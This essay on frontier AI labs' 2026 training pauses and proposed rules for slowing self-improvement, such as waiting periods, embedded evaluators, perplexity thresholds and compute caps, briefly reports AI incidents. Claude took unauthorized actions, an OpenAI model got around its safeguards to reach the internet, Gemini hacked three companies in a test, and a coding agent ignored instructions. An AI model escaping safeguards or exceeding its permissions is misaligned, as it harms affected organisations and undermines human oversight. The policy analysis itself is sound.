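At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to two incidents that came to light in late July. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

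Those 150 engineers were about 3% of the company's staff. Even with the pause, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. It also released a new version of Opus in September, ten days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing.

On 14 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be but would stay fast, and that pacing did not mean stopping. He added that measures such as monitoring had significant costs, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, Business Standard reports. It is unclear how long the whole pause lasted.

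News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had halted GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by Thanksgiving (26 November), as Mowshowitz noted in his weekly summary. Customers therefore waited at most about eight weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

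Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Argon was still being evaluated when Anthropic published its share prospectus in late October, so Google did not rush it to everyone. By Thanksgiving, people were also using Google's Gemini Neon and Gemini Carbon. One user wrote that Neon had solved problems no other model could. Mowshowitz called the feedback remarkably positive but mentioned that Google employees had amplified much of it.

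Google had safety problems too, and disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a test in May. But its autumn releases do not show that it sped up because OpenAI had paused. Google announced Argon two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, which is too little time to train a frontier model, so it must have started long before. The pause gave Google a few weeks of weaker competition.

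On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reported that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Anthropic used the time to move more staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay will continue if Amodei is not satisfied by January.

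Anthropic still had unreleased models to work with, and it disclosed on the day of the announcement that some of them had helped develop a new algorithm relevant to modern encryption. But the delay to internal deployment matters more for self-improvement than a delay to public release would, because it keeps the model from at least some of the company's own researchers.

The pauses in August and September followed incidents or worrying test results. Amodei said no incident prompted the November delay, which makes it the clearest case in 2026 of a frontier developer choosing to slow down without an emergency. A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for common safety standards, so that companies that take more care don't fall behind their rivals.

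### What the delays cost

In that essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had been a real competitive setback, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026). Amodei considered six weeks substantial because leads are rarely more than a few months among American companies and rarely more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese ones. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by only about four months, which makes six weeks about a third of that gap.

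Neither company estimated what it lost by delaying, but the prospectus Anthropic wrote for investors ahead of selling shares helps with a rough estimate. In it, Anthropic warned that being careful "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less cautious rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

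Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. At that rate, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks. If all of the growth came from new models, and every future model arrived six weeks late, Anthropic's revenue would be about 16% lower, or roughly $2.7 billion a quarter at its third-quarter size. The loss could be much smaller, because customers also find new uses for old models and Anthropic may make up some of the lost time. It could be larger if customers switched to a rival and stayed.

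Anthropic can afford a loss of that size. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and it raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November. But it has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay for even if sales slow. On these figures, a delay of a year or two, which Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, would be much harder to finance than a delay of six weeks.

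The warnings in the prospectus are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects. Companies routinely list many risks when they go public, as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company is more likely to get into trouble for leaving a risk out than for including one. Anthropic told investors that safety measures could slow it down, and that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. It was also unsure what return its safety spending would bring.

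Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the only step the company would take alone to pace itself was letting in evaluators. He also took its core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, without which the company expected to lose to its rivals. About a month later, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks, without its rivals doing the same. Either his reading was too harsh, or Anthropic considers a delay of that length short enough to fit its plan.

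It is unclear from Anthropic's summer pause how much caution slows a developer's growth. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the quarter when it paused some training and stopped work on new features. But Mowshowitz attributes the fall to several unpopular models, problems with data retention and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had also paused training that summer and still produced the model that put pressure on Anthropic. Over a few weeks, having the better model probably mattered more than whether a company had paused.

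Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay. A week earlier they had dipped below $83, the price at which the company first sold them. The rise might suggest that caution costs a developer nothing.

The rise in the share price is too little evidence to judge how investors respond to a delay. The shares had been trading for only 11 days and had already moved sharply without any news of a delay. The whole market had also been turbulent, and Mowshowitz writes that it had dropped so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Nvidia's chief executive. Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which investors might like for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company published its encryption result on the same day. The delay did not cause an immediate panic, but we can't tell from the rise how investors would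 react if a rival released a much better model in January.

### Are the delays real?

Customers can't see when a company doesn't train a model, as they can when it doesn't release one. Amodei announced on the last day of November that Anthropic had postponed a training run planned for that month, but outsiders had no way to know that the run had been planned. A company that was short of chips or unhappy with a design could present an ordinary delay as caution.

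OpenAI has the same difficulty with its competitors. Altman and Brockman cited the September pause as an example of a safety decision they had to make without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. OpenAI has published figures on how well its successive models predict text, partly to give the industry a common measure of progress. But the figures come from the company's own code and outsiders can't verify them, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that such figures are hard to compare between labs.

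The delays could also be good for business. Río Negro's *OpenAI evalúa frenar el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia artificial* mentions suspicions that the talk of slowing down is marketing. Calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable, and both companies had confidentially filed to sell shares by the time Altman spoke to his staff. Wang and Soni cite some analysts and experts who doubt that any leading lab would slow down if doing so might give rivals an advantage. Axios observed that "neither is stopping", although both companies had paused some work.

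Altman and Amodei would agree with that last point, since both say openly that they do not want to stop. The marketing theory fits the withholding of Mythos quite well, but it fits GPT-6.1 Astra badly, because OpenAI had to admit that its newest model behaved worse than the one already on sale. OpenAI also disclosed that after it restricted work on Astra in August, its researchers' extra use of other models made up for most of the drop in computing power. A company that only wanted to look cautious would have had little reason to publish that.

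Inventing a delay would be risky for Anthropic because it now has public shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them, although they would find it hard to prove that the November date had never been firm. A real delay can also be good publicity. Anthropic's prospectus told investors that the company expects the market to reward reliable and secure AI, and Amodei's race to the top depends on companies gaining from good behaviour. The danger is that a company can get much of the same reward for a delay in which it gives up little.

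Someone inside the company with access to its training schedule could best verify the delay. METR's staff had that kind of access to Anthropic, but they finished their work there before the postponed run was due to begin, so their assessment can't confirm the delay.

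## Slowing every developer at once

Anthropic's rivals did not have to match its six-week delay. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would give them all time for study without putting the careful ones at a disadvantage. Amodei asked Congress for such a rule in the essay that announced the delay. The law he wants would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit them to independent tests, let evaluators work inside the company, obey a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and hold a model back if safety had not kept up with its capabilities.

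### How a waiting period works

The speed limit is a waiting period between the end of a model's training and its first use in building later models. Anthropic's trial version lasts 14 days and covers each new model that advances the frontier. The company can still use the model for alignment, security and safety work during the wait. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the period. A version required by law would start at 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it.

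The effect depends on how long the company takes to develop each generation:

generations per year = 365 ÷ (development cycle + wait)

| Development cycle | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 15 days | 24.3 | 12.6 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

A 60-day wait reduces the number of generations a developer can build by a quarter if its cycle is 180 days, by half if it is 60 days, and by four-fifths if it is 15 days. The rule therefore slows developers only a little while people still do most of the research, and much more once AI has made the cycle short. However fast the research gets, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six, while a 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit.

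Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The comparison is a little generous. A control rod absorbs neutrons, so each split atom splits fewer others. In Burtsev's model of self-improvement, the equivalent would be lowering R, which determines whether a small improvement grows or dies away. A waiting period makes each cycle longer without changing R. With an R of 1.5 and a 60-day cycle, a small advantage takes at least 103 days to double. A 60-day wait delays the doubling to at least 205 days but doesn't prevent it. The wait does stop the cycle from shrinking towards zero, which would rule out the most explosive growth unless companies fit ever larger improvements into each generation.

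The table probably overstates the delay, because it assumes that work on the next model stops during the wait, when in practice the company's researchers can continue with the previous model. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project tried to account for this in a simulation. They generously assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. This delayed AI that could do all of a company's AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delayed the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from very wide ranges.

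In the same simulation, postponing a pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Still, if the simulation is roughly right, the 14-day rule could matter more than the postponement that made headlines, provided Anthropic follows the rule when progress is fastest.

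### Which models have to wait, and for what

A law that makes companies wait when they have a better model would have to specify which models the new one is compared with. Suppose the wait is 60 days, company A is 90 days ahead of company B, and each day that only A waits shortens its lead by a day. If the wait applies only to a model that beats everyone else's, A waits and B doesn't, so A's lead falls to 30 days. A's next 60-day wait puts B in front, and B then has to start waiting. If the wait applies whenever a model beats the same company's previous one, both companies wait and A stays 90 days ahead.

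Anthropic's phrase "advances the frontier" suggests the first reading. Amodei's phrase for the law, "significantly greater capabilities", could mean either. A rule based on the first reading would make leading less attractive, which might reduce racing, but it would also penalise any company far enough ahead to have time for study.

A company could avoid the wait by improving its model in many small steps, none of them significant, or by building better tools around an old model. It could also use an unfinished version of the new model for research during training, since the wait starts only when training ends. Lifland's simulation rules out the first method by applying the wait to every small improvement, so a real law would probably achieve less than the simulated one.

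The exemption for safety work is harder to police. An agent that finds faults in training code may make the next run faster as well as safer. To invent training methods that would reduce deception, Chen and colleagues' agents used the same kind of search that a company would use to improve a model's coding. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, complains that Anthropic draws the line between safety and capability work for itself. Its writer, who uses coding agents every day, likens the 14-day rule to a file of instructions for such an agent, and says one of his agents ignored an instruction written in capitals.

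Removing the exemption would defeat the purpose, since people need to examine the new model during the wait. A narrower exemption might let staff test the model without letting it do research of any kind. That would be easier to check, but safety researchers would lose their best available assistant for up to three months.

A developer's waiting period also leaves a gap if the developer sells the model during it, because a rival can buy access and use the model to develop something better. A law could forbid other American developers from doing this, but a developer abroad could ignore it. The original developer would have to delay the sale or block that kind of use, and blocking it would require recognising AI research among millions of ordinary coding requests.

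### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can't see whether a model is idle during its 14 days, but an evaluator with access to the company's records could check which model ran which job. This is much easier than determining whether the model is safe, although the evaluator would still have to judge what counts as safety work. The checking may matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep a promise to go slowly only if they can soon find out when a rival breaks it.

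Since mid-October, Anthropic has given six METR researchers employee-like access to new Claude models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. If the arrangement continues into January, the researchers may be able to see when the postponed training run begins and whether the 14-day rule is followed.

Mowshowitz supports embedded evaluators and thinks their access is incomplete because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He is more doubtful about mandatory risk reports, because a company that wants to game one probably can. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework that it wrote to comply with a California law and another that it treats as the real one. The major companies already test their models before release, so a law that only required tests would change little unless someone had the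 power to act on a bad result. Lifland backs Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, tests and evaluators, and thinks the government should be able to block a model's internal use as well as its release. He expects endless disputes about which models are too dangerous, but thinks that is better than letting companies judge for themselves.

### Measuring progress with perplexity

A waiting period limits how often a company can build on its own improvements. Another kind of rule would stop every company at an agreed level of capability until it met a safety condition. The companies would then need a common way to measure capability.

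In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The usual calculation looks only at the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

Suppose those probabilities are 0.5 for one token and 0.125 for the next. The average of their negative natural logs is 1.39, so the perplexity, where lower is better, is e^1.39, or about 4. This means the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

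Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on the company's own internal code. The perplexities in this table are calculated from his log-perplexities, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
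| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects models in the last range to have further transformative abilities, but he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will pass until they meet a concrete condition, such as having a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he has not suggested a number or a date for the first one.

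The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other work after pre-training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed all of that work. If AI systems learn to improve their successors mainly through reinforcement learning, a perplexity limit could miss that too. Pachocki accepts that the score does not reflect reasoning.

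Lower perplexity doesn't always mean a more accurate model either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions and 1% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, yet its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.47.

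Companies also have to be able to compare their scores. They train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and any test text that became public could end up in training data. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026), Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said that the companies' scores were not directly comparable. For a binding limit, an independent body would probably have to keep the test text secret and run the tests itself.

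Still, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz points out one advantage of perplexity over counting chips. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a chip count would not show. Perplexity would show at least the part that comes from better pre-training.

A week or so later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and they think the first test should be whether people can still monitor the model. They also want to limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

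The proposal is surprising coming from the heads of OpenAI, and it lacks details. Perplexity does not measure how far a model surpasses a person. InfoCom notes that the two men did not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

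### Limiting computing power

Under the last of Amodei's five parts, the government would block models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would rather limit the computing power that a company may use for AI research. One advantage of such a limit is that inspectors can count chips without first agreeing on what makes a model safe.

Researchers also could not avoid a cap on all AI research by switching models, which is how OpenAI's researchers got around the company's restrictions on Astra work in August. In Gan's simulated race, cutting the share of computing power that three companies used for capabilities from 50% to 7.7% lengthened the race from 18 months to 30, though the size of the effect depends on the settings Gan chose.

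A fixed cap would also loosen over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the same chips will do three times as much next year. Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep useful computation constant. They would also need to know the rate of improvement, which is one of the things companies try hardest to hide.

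Inspectors would have to find out how many chips a company has and what it does with them. Counting chips is feasible at the largest data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, but chips sold years ago may be scattered. Finding out what the chips are used for is much harder, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon, and the two look alike from outside the building. An evaluator who could read the company's job records might manage it today, but a foreign inspector without that access could not.

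### What companies and staff have agreed to

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. One version lists 1,171 signatories, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development across the whole field. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but argued that society may need the option of gaining more time and that nobody currently has the tools to do it.

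The signatories included senior leaders such as Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Several companies paused some work over the following months, but none stopped entirely.

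On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it also recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman thinks perplexity could help the companies keep their promise to develop common standards. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

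The accord doesn't seem to have ended the desire to lead, either. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company said after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A voluntary accord can help companies that already want to slow down by assuring them that others have made the same promise, but it gives companies that don't want to slow down no new reason to keep that promise.

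### Agreements and threats between countries

Amodei's waiting period would be an American law, so it wouldn't bind developers in China, the other serious contender. According to Exame, Altman said in September that companies should first do what they could themselves, but would most need government help with international coordination. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't let either government check what the other is building.

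Lifland wants much more than this. He thinks American companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The US government should then, in his view, try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI Futures Project calls its version of such a deal Plan A. If talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, the United States would switch to Plan B and resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

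Under Plan A, each country would need to know that the other was not secretly continuing. Plan B needs no agreement, but Washington could apply "as slowly as it could without losing" only if it knew how far ahead it was. Comparing public models gives a rough estimate, such as ChinaTalk's six to seven months, but leaves out what developers in either country are using internally. An error of three months would be about half of the lead.

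Lifland also mentions a proposal he calls Plan S, a draft treaty with a complete example agreement. It is based on the view that the risks might justify slowing or stopping AI progress for decades. Countries would begin with limited steps and build up to the full agreement in stages. They would also find existing AI chips and monitor them. The treaty would need the most thorough inspection of any option here, because a stop lasting decades would give cheaters that long to profit. Starting in stages is sensible because inspectors could learn on the easy cases, though the hard cases are the ones that would worry governments.

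Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that countries could restrain one another without a treaty. If a country seemed about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would deter it by threatening to sabotage the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, agrees that a country facing a rival's superintelligence might well consider preventive action, including war.

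The threat works only if a country can tell in time that its rival is close. It may notice a new data centre the size of a town, but it probably won't notice an algorithm that makes an existing one ten times as useful, and a software-only intelligence explosion would consist entirely of improvements of that kind. A government with poor information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Spies could reduce the uncertainty, but deterrence also depends on each side knowing how much the other knows, and neither could be sure of that. A threat between governments also doesn't slow the race between American companies, and it might make the US government want them to finish sooner.

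In late 2026, therefore, none of the three approaches could rely on adequate verification. Governments could monitor the construction of very large data centres, and evaluators could inspect some companies that invited them. But nobody had shown how to confirm what a cluster of chips was computing in another country if that country's government objected.

### Objections to binding rules

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes two objections in the Freedom Bunker piece. The first is that rules written for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut everyone else out. Anthropic's June framework for legislation partly answers this. It covers only very capable models from developers above certain levels of revenue and spending, so a small company that uses AI to edit videos would not have to wait.

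The objection is stronger for a company that wants to reach the frontier. If everybody waits equally, the leaders keep their leads, and Amodei runs one of the leading companies. A rule that made only the front-runner wait would answer the objection better, but the front-runner would have less reason to support it.

Le Pogam's second objection is that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei asks for a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That reduces the danger of abuse, but an agency that can stop any frontier model will still attract people who want to use that power for other purposes. A fixed waiting period is safer in this respect than a power to block models because it leaves officials fewer decisions to make.

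Others worry that slowing down would let China catch up. By Lifland's figures, a 60-to-90-day rule would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and the United States would still have most of its six-to-seven-month lead at that point. By the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work, the delay would have grown to between 3.5 and 5 months, leaving a lead of roughly 1 to 3.5 months. These figures assume that China would neither slow down nor speed up in response. Amodei also wants Congress to pass three bills intended to hold China back. Mowshowitz supports them, though he has not read them in full.

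Slower progress also means people wait longer for the benefits, including new medicines, and some will die waiting. This is a much weaker objection to a waiting period than to a halt, because doctors, scientists and everyone else could use a new model at once for anything except building better AI. The harm would come when the next generation arrived a few months late, and it would have to be weighed against the chance of never getting the benefits at all.

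Those same small numbers are a reason to doubt that a waiting period will be enough. Lifland welcomes it but calls for a longer one, since two months is short compared with the many years he thinks researchers need. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and impose criminal penalties. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

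A ban would need careful wording. If it defined "self-improving AI" to include every use of a model to write training code, it would outlaw what all these companies do every day. If it covered only a system that builds its successor with no human involved, a company could comply by having one person click "approve". A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty, because it applies however much of the work a person did. But a ban that covered the right systems would protect people better than a short wait, if Congress could define those systems and other countries joined in.

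*Pacing the Frontier* offers a way around part of the disagreement, since people who differ on whether to slow down now can still agree to build the tools for slowing down later. Training evaluators, developing measures that are comparable across companies, and finding inspection methods that work would all take longer than an emergency allows. This seems to me the strongest argument for starting early. It is a poor reason to delay simpler tools that companies could adopt now, such as a waiting period checked by evaluators. Using these now would also show where they fail while the consequences are still small.

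### What was law in early December 2026

No American federal law required frontier developers to observe a waiting period, admit evaluators or stop at a capability threshold. Trump had issued an executive order on AI, but Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei was already asking him to go further and make tests mandatory for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

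California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Calvin says Anthropic's framework for that law contains no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, a company could comply with the law and still use a new model to develop its successor the day training ended.

Congress could also weaken state laws before it passed a strong one of its own. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a good deal of state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than nothing. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in his November essay that any federal bill should mainly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the bill should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes.

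According to Punto Informatico, a law may be more likely once the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, takes over in January. Trump could still veto it.
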